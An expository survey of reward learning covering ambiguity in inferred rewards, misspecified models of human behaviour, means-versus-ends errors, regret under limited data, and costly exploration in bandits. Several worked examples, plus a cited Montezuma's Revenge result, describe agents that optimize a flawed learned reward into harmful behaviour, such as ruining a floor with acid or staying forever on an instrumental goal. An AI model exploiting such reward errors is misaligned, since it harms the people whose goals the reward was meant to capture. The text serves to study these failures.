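A person who never errs gives the learner less information than one who errs in a known way. Suppose a robot has enough charge to reach only one room, and a sticking door makes one of its actions a gamble that leads to the kitchen or the attic with equal probability. From error-free comparisons, the robot learns that the person prefers the kitchen to the bedroom and the bedroom to the attic. Rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1 for the three rooms fit these preferences, but so do 10, 2 and 1. The gamble is worth 1.75 with the first set of rewards and 5.5 with the second, while the bedroom is worth 2 with either, so the robot does not know whether to gamble. It could find out by asking the person to compare gambles.

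This advantage of noisy answers depends on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair of fragments many times. Skalse and colleagues note that many other kinds of noise would not reveal the size of the difference between two rewards.

### Ranking the sources

One data source is at least as informative as another if any two rewards that give the same data from it also give the same data from the other. By this measure, noisy comparisons of fragments rank above noisily rational demonstrations, which rank above optimal demonstrations. Similarly, a source's ambiguity doesn't matter for a particular use if any two rewards that give the same data from the source also give the same result in that use. A single diagram can therefore show both data sources and uses, with the reward function itself at the top.

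A learner that loses information at one stage cannot recover it later. For example, if it estimates the value of each action as an intermediate step, it can no longer distinguish (4, 0) from (0, 4) using anything it computes from those values.

Some sources cannot be ranked against each other because each can rule out reward changes that the other cannot. For example, exact action values can be used to detect shaping but not redistribution, while the exact total reward of each complete run can be used to detect redistribution but not shaping with zero potential at the start. An agent with both kinds of data would know the reward of every transition it can reach, because any change undetectable from both would have to be a shaping term that averages to zero after every action, and with γ below 1 the only such term is zero. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two unranked sources always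 reduces the ambiguity, but they find that most common sources leave similar ambiguities as long as the environment stays the same.

For an agent that will stay in that environment and follow an optimal policy, this is mostly harmless. Optimal demonstrations, noisy demonstrations, noisy comparisons and scored runs all suffice, and only error-free comparisons can be insufficient, as with the sticking door. But real training often stops before reaching the best policy. Two rewards with the same best policy can rank the inferior ones differently, so an agent that ends up with an inferior policy may need more information than this result suggests. The ranking also compares sources after unlimited data, so it ignores how much human effort each one takes. A source that ranks high may need far more effort to provide that information.

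### When harmless ambiguity becomes harmful

Suppose the agent can choose between a safe action worth 1 and an uncertain action that leads to x or y. In training, x and y are equally likely. If the rewards for x and y are either (4, 0) or (0, 4), the uncertain action averages 2, so the agent should take it whichever of the two rewards it has learned.

The agent then moves to an environment where the same action leads to x with probability 0.9.

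| Reward for x and y | Average in training | Average after the change | Better action after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 2 | 3.6 | Uncertain |
| (0, 4) | 2 | 0.4 | Safe |

If the agent has learned (4, 0) and the true reward is (0, 4), it takes the uncertain action and loses 0.6. If it has learned (0, 4) and the true reward is (4, 0), it takes the safe action and loses 2.6. Both rewards fit the training data perfectly, so the designers could not have detected the error by testing in the training environment. Many robots face the same problem because they learn in a simulation whose transition probabilities differ somewhat from those of the real world.

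Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. Wherever the transition probabilities differ between the two environments, redistributing reward can give an action any average reward in the new environment without changing its average in the old one. For example, rewards of 124.5 for x and −120.5 for y still average 2 in training, but they make the uncertain action look worth 100 after the change. The result covers every source whose data can be computed from action values, including optimal and noisily rational demonstrations.

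The theorem puts no limit on the size of rewards, which matters when the environments are similar. If the probability of x rises only slightly, to 0.51, the action's average reward can equal 100 only if the reward for x is 4,902. If the designer knows that all rewards lie between 0 and 4, the average must lie between 1.96 and 2.04. If the probability rises to 0.9 instead, the average can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6. So when rewards have known bounds, small differences between environments cause only small errors at each step, though these can add up over a long task.

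The theorem also assumes that the reward may depend on the next state, whereas many earlier analyses let it depend only on the current state and the action. Cao and colleagues justify this simpler form by noting that, in a single environment, a planner can replace each reward with its average over next states. Under the simpler form, redistribution is impossible, and the agent would predict a value of 2 in the new environment. That prediction is wrong if the owner cares whether the result is x or y. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the simpler form hides part of the ambiguity.

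### Measuring the worst case

The test for tolerance gives only a pass or a fail. Suppose one candidate reward gives 1, 0 and 0 to three actions and another gives 0.99, 1 and 0. The best actions differ, so the test fails, even though an agent that always takes the first action loses at most 0.01. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) replaces the test with a measure of how large the loss can be.

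They treat each piece of feedback as a constraint on the true reward. A demonstration might require that the demonstrator's policy come within some margin of the best, and a comparison that one run have at least as much total reward as another. The feasible set contains the rewards that satisfy every constraint. The intended use consists of a set of options x and a loss L(r, x), the cost of choosing x if r is the true reward. Their rule selects the option with the smallest worst-case loss:

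choose x to minimize the maximum of L(r, x) over all r in the feasible set.

They call the resulting worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for that use. If the options are policies and the loss is regret, the rule is minimax regret, which a later section covers.

Suppose the feasible set contains all reward functions with values between 0 and 4 that average 2 in training, and a learner must predict the uncertain action's value when x has a probability of 0.9. The true value may be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6, so predicting the midpoint, 2, limits the error to 1.6. Most existing methods instead pick one reward function that fits the data and treat it as the truth. A learner that picked a reward of 4 for x and 0 for the other outcome would predict 3.6 and could be wrong by 3.2.

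Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, makes predictions of this kind. It estimates how much better one policy is than another under the unknown reward. It first uses sample runs to estimate how often each policy takes each action in each state. It then searches the feasible set for the rewards that give the largest and smallest differences between the policies, M and m. Both searches are convex optimization problems, for which efficient methods exist. The algorithm outputs (M + m)/2 as its estimate and (M − m)/2 as the worst-case error.

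With a chosen high probability, the estimate's error is at most the uninformativeness plus a small number ε, and the reported worst-case error is within ε of the correct one. The number of runs needed to estimate each policy grows roughly as SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the length of the task, and ξ is a margin by which at least one reward must satisfy all the constraints. The algorithm therefore needs many more runs when the constraints leave little room.

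In an illustration of Rob-ReL, a driver named Alice passes balls, squares and triangles on a three-lane road. She values them at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 respectively, but the algorithm is not given these values. It has to estimate, from six pieces of feedback, how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The correct answer is 0.39. Given the feedback, the difference could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL returns the midpoint, 0.2, with a possible error of up to 0.82. Using an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could have led to an error of up to 1.64. The range that Rob-ReL computes includes both negative and positive numbers, so the six pieces of feedback do not even settle which way of driving Alice prefers, and only more feedback could settle it.

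Rob-ReL compares two given policies but does not search for a good one, which Lazzati and Metelli name as their main limitation. Its guarantee also holds only if the feasible set contains the true reward, and the set may not contain it if the model of how people choose is wrong.

### Which further data help

The easiest remedy for the agent facing x and y is to ask a person to compare the two outcomes directly, because a single answer rules out either (4, 0) or (0, 4). But even the most informative comparisons cannot teach the agent about transitions that cannot happen in the training environment. For example, a robot trained in a bungalow can get perfect feedback on everything it does there and still not know how bad it is to fall down stairs.

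Demonstrations in other environments also help. Suppose the agent watches a noisily rational person in two environments and infers from her choices that the uncertain action is worth 2 when the result with reward x has probability 0.5, and 3.6 when that result has probability 0.9. The equations 0.5x + 0.5y = 2 and 0.9x + 0.1y = 3.6 have only one solution, x = 4 and y = 0. An action with three possible results would require three different environments.

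Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are usually enough if the reward depends only on the state and the action. Their demonstrator maximizes reward plus a bonus, with weight λ, for varying her actions. If π(a|s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s, then for any state values v whatsoever, exactly one reward explains her policy:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next states).

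With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 40 numbers. The four action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the expert's policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, and the 10 state values remain free. A second environment gives a second formula for the same reward. Subtracting one formula from the other eliminates the reward and leaves 40 equations for 20 unknown state values. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that this happens exactly when the rank of the equations is one less than the number of unknowns, here 19. Nearly identical environments can meet this condition, but small errors in the estimated policies then cause large errors in the reward.

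Observing two demonstrators with different discount factors in the same environment can help determine the reward, but only if the learner knows the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) examines a small example with two demonstrators whose discount factors are unknown. For every pair of discount factors tried, some reward reproduced both policies exactly. About 40 percent of these rewards generalized poorly to new tasks.

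An agent inferring a reward from behavior needs to observe fewer environments if it can choose them. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that a learner that can set any transition probabilities can recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible with a logarithmic number of experiments. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) proves that for any reward that depends only on the state, there is a single environment in which optimal behavior reveals the reward up to scale and an added constant. That environment depends on the reward, so an agent can use it to check a guess but does not know in advance which one to build. In the paper's experiments, the learner opened and closed doors in a maze while a simulated partner who knew the locations of three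 prizes steered a cart. Watching more runs in the same maze improved the learner's estimate of the reward, but watching runs in new mazes improved it much more.

A laboratory can usually offer only a fixed list of environments, such as a few floor surfaces or object weights, and demonstrations are expensive. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to choose the environment for each demonstration. Their algorithm first cycles through the whole list to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then requests each demonstration in the environment that would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that earlier data left uncertain. After n rounds, the loss in the worst environment on the list is of order 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The loss shrinks faster than the error in the estimated reward, which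 falls like 1/√n, because near the best policy the loss grows only with the square of that error.

In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward that transferred equally well. The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how noisy the demonstrator is. The rate does not depend on the number of environments, although the bound on the initial cycling phase grows with it. In an unlisted environment, some error may remain no matter how many demonstrations the agent collects, because none of the listed environments reveals the part of the reward that matters there.

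## Learning the wrong reward from a wrong model of the human

A learner needs a behavioral model to infer a reward from behavior. This model is a rule for how a person's reward leads to her actions. So far the learner has had the right rule, and the only difficulty has been that several rewards fit the data. If the model is misspecified, meaning the rule is wrong, the learner can match every observation and still settle on a reward that leads the agent to do harm.

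### Preferences and mistakes can look the same

Suppose the cleaning robot's owner never cleans the attic. She may not care about it, or she may care a lot and keep putting it off. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is a planner that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, biases and bad habits. A pair explains her behavior if p(R) is the policy she follows.

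Any reward function can explain a person's behavior if it is paired with the right planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the policy she actually follows. More observation doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the learner knows her policy perfectly. Watching her in other environments may not help either, because a planner can have different biases in each one.

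The robot therefore risks a large loss whatever it does. Suppose it has two actions and rewards lie between −1 and 1. If it takes the first action with probability q, its regret is 2q when the true rewards for the first and second actions are −1 and 1, and 2(1 − q) when they are 1 and −1. At least one of these regrets is 1 or more, and the largest possible regret is 2. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general form of this result from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*.

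Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones, three of which are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Produces her policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
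| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action she takes, 0 for the others | She wants exactly what she does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action she takes, 0 for the others | She does exactly what she wants to avoid |

Any program that specifies a pair explaining her behavior can also produce that behavior with one short extra step, applying the planner to the reward. So no such pair can be much simpler than her behavior. Each pair in the table needs only a description of her behavior and a few more lines of code, so it is close to the minimum complexity. A robot that accepted the second explanation would copy her mistakes, and one that accepted the third would choose any action other than hers.

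Reversing the sign of the correct reward gives a fourth bad explanation. The planner −p treats a reward R the way p treats −R, so (−p, −R) produces the same behavior as (p, R). The minus signs add almost nothing to the program's length, so we can't reliably distinguish what she wants from its opposite by preferring the simpler explanation.

These results assume a reasonable programming language. The correct pair would be the simplest in a language that had a one-character code for it. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any reasonable explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. Their evidence includes an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A correct planner would have to specify how strong this bias is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The sign reversal doesn't depend on this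 conjecture.

People often agree when they judge each other's preferences and mistakes. Since the same impossibility result applies to people, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior.

One of their examples is a poker player who holds a full house and decides to call. Of the 990 hands her opponent could have, only one beats hers. She may want his money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds that one hand. The two rewards are opposites, but both lead her to call. Knowing how she reached the decision would show an observer which reward she has, provided the observer could tell which parts of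 her reasoning represented the cards and which represented her opponent's mood.

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions, combined with enough data, will suffice. A learner might start from a noisily rational planner and adjust it to fit systematic errors. Skalse and Abate describe two relevant empirical studies. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the behavioral model and the reward in separate steps and had significant practical difficulties. Chan and colleagues found that wrong behavioral models could cause large errors in the learned reward, but that more accurate models reduced these errors.

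### How wrong the model can be

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which errors the common behavioral models tolerate. Suppose the learner assumes model f while the person behaves according to g. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward R₂ that satisfies

f(R₂) = g(R₁),

where R₁ is the true reward. One standard for success is that R₂ always has the same best policies as R₁. A stricter standard is that R₂ ranks all policies in the same order.

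The noisily rational model can be wrong in many ways and still meet the first standard, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Suppose the kitchen, bedroom and attic are worth 3, 2 and 1 to the owner, but she picks them with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 because the attic is next to her study. A robot that assumes noisy rationality with β = 1 treats differences in log probability as differences in reward. It concludes that the kitchen is worth 0.92 more than the bedroom, and the attic 0.41 more than the bedroom. The robot correctly starts with the kitchen. But if the kitchen is locked, it goes to the attic instead of the bedroom, which is worth 1 more to the owner.

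By the stricter standard, the noisily rational model tolerates only a wrong value of β, which changes the scale of the learned reward but not the ranking. The model that assumes optimal behavior tolerates no error by either standard. For example, if the owner habitually starts in the attic, a learner using this model concludes that the attic should come first.

None of the usual models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even by the first standard. This matters in practice because designers often pick the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that a nearly correct value is not guaranteed to lead to similar policies, contrary to what they presumed in 2022. They use a distance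 between rewards that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite order. However small the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, the learned reward can be about 0.5 from the true one, which is roughly the distance between almost all pairs of rewards.

For example, suppose the owner chooses between a reward of 89.5 now and 100 next year, and her discount factor is 0.9. Waiting is worth 90 to her, 0.5 more than the immediate reward, so with β = 1 she waits 62 percent of the time. The robot knows that the later reward is 100 but assumes a discount factor of 0.91, so it values waiting at 91. To explain why she waits 62 percent of the time, it sets the immediate reward at 90.5. As long as it plans with 0.91, the two errors cancel and it waits, as she usually would. If a designer then corrects the discount factor to 0.9, the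 robot compares 90.5 with 90 and takes the immediate reward.

The error in the learned reward is 0.01 × 100 = 1. If the later reward were 10,000, the error would be 100. As with small differences between environments, the worst cases depend on rewards of unlimited size.

Skalse and Abate also consider people whose policy differs slightly from the one the learner expects. Suppose the owner values the kitchen just 0.01 more than the bedroom. With β = 1, she picks the kitchen 50.25 percent of the time, compared with 49.75 percent if her preference were reversed. A model that is off by half a percentage point can therefore reverse the learned preference. Sampling error alone can do the same, since it is typically half a percentage point after 10,000 choices. Skalse and Abate prove that this sensitivity to model error affects every behavioral model in which small changes in reward cause small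 changes in policy.

This last result is less serious than it sounds for an agent that stays in the same environment. The distance measure rescales all rewards, so reversing a preference of 0.01 counts as much as reversing a preference of 100, although the owner barely notices the first. All these results also describe the worst case, in which a single bad pair of rewards can break the guarantee. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible rewards could remove such pairs, as long as the true reward stays in the set.

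### Mistaking a means for an end

Errors in the behavioral model can also follow a pattern. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, the assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. In the second case, health is her terminal goal, something she wants for its own sake, and eating vegetables is an instrumental goal, a means to it.

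The standard method of learning from comparisons doesn't make this distinction. It assumes that a person compares two fragments of behavior by the rewards within them. But people also consider what is likely to happen next. The paper models this by adding the value of the final state to the rewards collected before it:

score of a fragment = rewards before the final state + V(final state).

V(s) is the total reward, relative to the long-run average, that the person expects from state s onward if the agent acts optimally. Her choices between fragments follow the earlier formula for noisy comparisons, with β = 1 and these scores in place of total rewards.

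Now suppose that the learner has unlimited comparisons, each between two single steps from the same state, and that the comparisons link all the states, directly or through a chain. The paper proves that the reward learned by the standard method then equals V plus a constant. The two steps start in the same state, so her answers depend only on the difference in value between the states where they end. The learner's model has no term for future reward, so it treats that difference as a difference in immediate reward.

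The paper uses a three-state environment to show how much harm this can do. In the common state, the action "move" leads to the instrumental goal with probability ε, and otherwise the agent remains where it is. From the instrumental goal, "move" always leads to the terminal goal. The action "stay" keeps the agent in place in the common state and at the instrumental goal. The agent always returns from the terminal goal to the common state. The true rewards are 0 in the common state, −1 at the instrumental goal and M at the terminal goal.

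Let ε = 0.1 and M = 13. An agent that always moves spends an average of ten steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 12 in twelve steps, an average of 1 per step, the best possible.

The terminal goal gives a reward of 13, which is 12 above this average, and the agent then returns to the common state. The instrumental goal gives a reward of −1, which is 2 below average, and leads to the terminal goal, so its value is −2 + 12 = 10. In the common state, the agent receives 1 less than average on each of ten steps and then reaches a state worth 10, so the common state's value is 0.

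| State | True reward | Value and learned reward | Share of time if always moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 10/12 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 10 | 1/12 |
| Terminal goal | 13 | 12 | 1/12 |

The learner can get these numbers from two kinds of comparison. At the instrumental goal, the person prefers moving on to the terminal goal over staying 88 percent of the time, because the values differ by 2. The learner infers that the terminal goal's reward is only 2 higher than the instrumental goal's, when the true difference is 14. At the common state, the person almost always prefers reaching the instrumental goal over staying, so the learner assigns that goal a reward of 10.

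Under the learned reward, an agent that always moves averages (10 + 12)/12 = 1.83, while one that stays at the instrumental goal averages 10. The agent therefore stays, and its true average is −1, the worst possible in this environment. The person valued the instrumental goal because it leads to something else, but the agent receives the learned reward again for every step it spends there.

Potential shaping would avoid this, because it takes back the bonus when the agent leaves a state. A reward equal to each action's advantage, which is how much worse the action is than the best one available, would also avoid it. At the instrumental goal, moving has an advantage of 0 and staying has an advantage of −2. The paper cites Knox and colleagues, who note that an exact advantage function preserves the best policies. In their experiments, however, agents did poorly when the learned reward only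 approximated it.

Longer fragments contain more actual rewards, so the learned reward becomes a mixture of reward and value. With the numbers above, the agent still stays at the instrumental goal if value makes up more than about 20 percent of the mixture. With ε = 0.01 and M = 103, the threshold falls to about 2 percent. The paper proves that for any nonzero share of value, staying is the best policy under the learned reward when ε is small enough and M is large enough.

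The paper proves this severe loss only for the three-state example, although its result that the learned reward equals V holds for any finite environment that meets the data condition. According to the paper, similar trouble is likely wherever an agent can't often return to high-reward states but can easily return to unrewarding states on the way to them. It cites an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to cross a ladder to get a key. The learned reward gave the agent credit for reaching the top rung, and the trained agent stayed there indefinitely. This is evidence from a trained system, but the learned reward in such a system probably isn't the exact mixture of reward and value that the theorem requires.

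A better model of comparisons would include the value of what comes after each fragment of behavior. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) proposes another model, in which people judge a fragment by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of optimal behavior. The learner then needs information about which policy produced each fragment, or it may attribute a difference in skill to luck.

### Why low training error does not guarantee low regret

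Even a learner with the right model of the human makes some errors when its data are limited. Designers usually measure these errors on the same kind of data that they used for training. Let D(s, a) be the share of those data in which the agent takes action a in state s. The training error of a learned reward R₂ is its average distance from the true reward R₁:

error = sum over all s and a of D(s, a) × |R₂(s, a) − R₁(s, a)|.

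Suppose that in 999 of every 1,000 examples, the robot washes a stone floor with soap, for a true reward of 0.8. In the other example, it uses an acid that ruins the stone, for a true reward of 0. The learned reward is correct for soap but is 1 for acid. The training error is 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. A robot that maximizes the learned reward always uses the acid, so its regret is 0.8.

Optimization moved the robot from the common case, where the learned reward was accurate, to the rare one, where it was wrong. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a distribution shift caused by the policy, and argues that designers should judge a learned reward by the value of the policy it produces. For language models, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) compared the error of learned rewards with the regret from optimizing them. When the system generated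 several answers and kept the one with the highest learned reward, some results did not fit the expected relationship between error and regret.

Low training error guarantees low regret if the data cover every action well enough. Suppose the agent makes a single choice, and each action makes up at least a fraction p of the data. The regret is at most the error on the best action plus the error on the chosen one, and this sum is at most the training error divided by p. With a training error of 0.001 and p = 0.1, regret is at most 0.01. In the floor example, p is 0.001, so the bound is 1, which rules out nothing. With a million possible actions, p is at most one in a million, so the training error would have to be tiny for the bound to be useful.

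One response is to give more weight to training examples that resemble what the new policy does. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes such a method and bounds its estimation error. In the floor example, if the new policy always used the acid, the one acid example would get a weight of 1,000. The learner would then detect its mistake, but its estimate would depend heavily on very few examples.

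Another response is to regularize with a KL penalty, as in Goldilocks' law. Here the penalty keeps the new policy close to the one that produced the data. The temperature τ is 1/λ, where λ is the optimization pressure, so a lower temperature means a weaker penalty.

| Temperature τ | Probability of using the acid | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.006 |
| 0.05 | 5.2% | 0.04 |
| 0.03 | 44% | 0.35 |
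| 0.02 | 96% | 0.77 |

Regularization keeps the regret small at high temperatures, but every policy in the table is worse than the original, whose regret was 0.0008. The policy also goes from mostly harmless to very bad over a narrow range of temperatures.

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a more general bound for regularized policies, in which regret is at most a constant times the error in the estimated action values. The constant is inversely proportional to both the temperature τ and 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. All else being equal, it doubles when τ halves and grows tenfold when γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99. It also grows when the best policy often visits states that are rare in the data. The regret in this bound includes the penalty for leaving the original policy, so low regret does not by itself mean that little true reward is lost.

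The penalty also limits the robot when the learned reward is right. Suppose the rare product is an excellent cleaner, really worth 1, instead of an acid. The data and the learned reward would be the same, and at a temperature of 0.1 the robot would still use the product only 0.7 percent of the time, losing about 0.2 on an average floor.

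## Learning when the reward is often not shown

A robot that almost never uses an unfamiliar cleaner will never find out how good it is. An agent can settle on an inferior choice because it stops gathering information, even if every reward it sees is correct. Stopping is sometimes the best decision available, but it can also result from a faulty exploration method.

### When it makes sense to stop looking

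A two-armed bandit is a slot machine with two levers, or arms, whose average payouts the player doesn't know. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, applied this model to a seller who doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at each price. The seller can learn about a price only by charging it, just as the player can learn about an arm only by pulling it. As Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) explain in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, Rothschild showed that a seller who follows the best possible policy is not, in general, certain to learn the truth about demand eventually.

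Suppose a player knows that arm A pays 0.6 per round. Arm B pays 0.9 in every round with probability 0.3, and otherwise 0.2 in every round, so a single try shows her which. B's expected payout is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, so trying it loses 0.19 on average in the first round. With probability 0.3, she then gains 0.3 in every later round, and otherwise she goes back to A. The average gain is 0.09 per later round. If play never ends and her discount factor is γ, she should try B only if

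0.09 × γ/(1 − γ) > 0.19,

which requires γ to be above 0.68. With γ = 0.6, her best policy is to play A forever, although there is a 30 percent chance that B is better.

Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, found the same pattern in a more general model. A decision-maker's beliefs eventually settle, but not always on the truth, even if she acts optimally. This result depends on discounting, because if the player valued all future rounds equally, a gain of 0.09 per round would eventually outweigh any fixed loss. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) lists overlooking this condition among the myths about bandits, and cites Kelly's proof that a standard bandit rule learns completely when there is no discounting.

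### When an agent stops by mistake

Harrison and colleagues study a seller who considers only the next customer and knows that one of two demand models is correct. The probability of a sale at price p is 1.4 − 0.9p in the first model and 0.8 − 0.3p in the second. The best price is 0.78 under the first model and 1.33 under the second. At a price of 1, the probability of a sale is 0.5 in both models.

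Suppose the seller gives the second model a probability of two thirds. Averaged over the two models, his predicted probability of a sale at price p is then 1 − 0.5p, and the price that maximizes expected revenue from the next customer is 1. The probability of a sale at that price is the same under both models, so his beliefs don't change whether or not the customer buys, and he charges 1 forever. He earns an average of 0.5 per customer, when he could earn 0.544 if the first model is right or 0.533 if the second is.

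Charging 1.1 instead would reduce his expected revenue by only 0.005 per customer. Under the two models, customers buy 41 and 47 percent of the time at that price, so a few hundred customers would usually be enough to tell which model is right. Knowing the right model is worth about 0.037 per later customer. A seller who expects many thousands of customers should therefore experiment, but a rule based only on the next sale gives no weight to what he would learn.

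Harrison and colleagues prove that the seller's beliefs converge to the truth exponentially fast if the seller avoids every price at which the two predictions are nearly equal. They also give two modified versions of the short-sighted rule, both of which keep the expected loss relative to a seller who knows the demand model below a constant, however many customers arrive.

An optimal policy can also end at the uninformative price. Harrison and colleagues cite McLennan, who found pairs of linear demand models for which this can happen to a seller who discounts future profits. So an agent that has stopped learning isn't necessarily exploring badly. To judge whether it is, we have to compare the reward it would give up to make another observation with the reward it could expect to gain from the information.

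### Paying for each reward

The player and the seller see every reward they earn. In active reinforcement learning, the agent chooses both an action and whether to observe the resulting reward at a query cost c. Krueger and colleagues define its objective as total reward, including the rewards it doesn't see, minus total query costs. If μ* is the average payout of the best arm, the regret over n rounds of a bandit is

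regret = expected sum over all rounds of (μ* − reward + c if the agent queries).

Schulze and Evans give the example of a medical trial in which doctors charge £5,000 to evaluate each additional patient. After 200 patients, the two treatments look almost equally good. Whether to continue depends on the price of an evaluation, which the standard bandit model leaves out.

Now suppose the player of arms A and B has to pay c = 2 to see a payout. If she never pays, she plays A throughout and earns 0.6n. If she pays to see B's payout in the first round, she expects 0.41 − 2 in that round and 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69 in each later round.

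| Rounds | Never observe | Observe B once | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.00 | 4.62 | −1.38 |
| 25 | 15.00 | 14.97 | −0.03 |
| 26 | 15.60 | 15.66 | +0.06 |
| 100 | 60.00 | 66.72 | +6.72 |

Observing is worthwhile only if the task lasts at least 26 rounds. If observing did not reduce the agent's reward, 4 rounds would be enough. An agent with 25 rounds is right not to observe, but it has a 30 percent chance of keeping the worse arm to the end, which would reduce its total reward by 7.5. In a task that never ends, observing is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.96, so an agent with γ = 0.95 does not observe and has a 30 percent chance of keeping the worse arm forever.

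These thresholds depend on which payouts the agent can pay to see. *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning* (2021) describes a model by Seldin and colleagues in which the agent can pay to see the payout of an arm it did not play. In that model, the player could keep playing A while paying to see B's payouts, and observing would be worthwhile with 24 or more rounds. The paper itself studies a strict budget, which limits the number of observations instead of charging for each one.

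In a bandit with a fixed query cost, the best strategy is to query for a while and then never again. If a query isn't worth its cost in one round, it won't be worth it in the next, because the agent will know no more and will have less time to use the answer.

The query cost also increases the regret from choosing between similar arms. If two arms differ by Δ in mean reward, telling them apart takes about 1/Δ² observations. In an ordinary bandit, each observation of the worse arm loses only Δ, for a total of about 1/Δ. In an active bandit, each observation also loses the query cost c, for a total of about c/Δ². An agent that guesses instead risks losing Δ in each of n rounds, or nΔ in total. Regret is highest at the gap where learning and guessing lose the same amount, and it is of order n^(1/2) in an ordinary bandit and n^(2/3) in an active one. For a million rounds, ignoring constants,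 that is 1,000 compared with 10,000.

### Estimating what an observation is worth

The example with arms A and B is easy because one observation is enough to choose between them. When payouts are noisy, an agent that considers only one observation at a time can stop querying too early. Suppose arm A still pays 0.6, while B pays 1 or 0 at random. With probability 0.2, B pays 1 in 90 percent of rounds, and otherwise in 20 percent. After one success, B's expected payout is 0.57, still below 0.6, so no single observation can change the agent's choice. An agent that plans only one query ahead therefore assigns the query no value. But after two successes, B's expected payout is 0.78, and the agent should switch to B.

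Solving the problem exactly requires considering every possible sequence of observations. For K arms that pay 1 or 0, the number of situations over n rounds grows as n^(2K). With six arms and 10,000 rounds, that is about 10⁴⁸, so Krueger and colleagues use approximations.

Their *mind-changing cost heuristic* estimates how many queries in a row it would take to change the agent's mind about which arm is best. If the agent has observed the second-best arm T times and its estimated average is Δ below the best, the estimate is 2 × ((T + 1)Δ)², rounded up. With ten observations and a gap of 0.2, the estimate is 10 queries, for a total cost of 20 at c = 2. The agent queries again only if this total is less than an adjustable factor times the regret it expects from committing to its favorite arm now. In simulations with 10,000 rounds and query costs of 2 and 50, the heuristic never quite beat the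 best alternative, but its performance held up better across the two costs. Some of the alternatives did poorly because they ignored the cost.

In a task with several states, the agent can also save money by not asking about rewards it will receive whatever it does. For example, the starting position in chess occurs once in every game, so its reward cannot affect any choice. To exploit this, Krueger and colleagues estimate the value of information for each state and action. They compare how well the agent would do per episode if it knew that reward with how well it does now. The agent then queries the state and action

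N = k × (episodes left) × (value of information) / c

times, where k is an adjustable factor. In the example with A and B, knowing B is worth 0.09 per round. With k = 1 and c = 2, N reaches 1 at 23 rounds, slightly earlier than the correct threshold of 26. The formula ignores the reward that the agent gives up by trying B, a limitation that Krueger and colleagues acknowledge.

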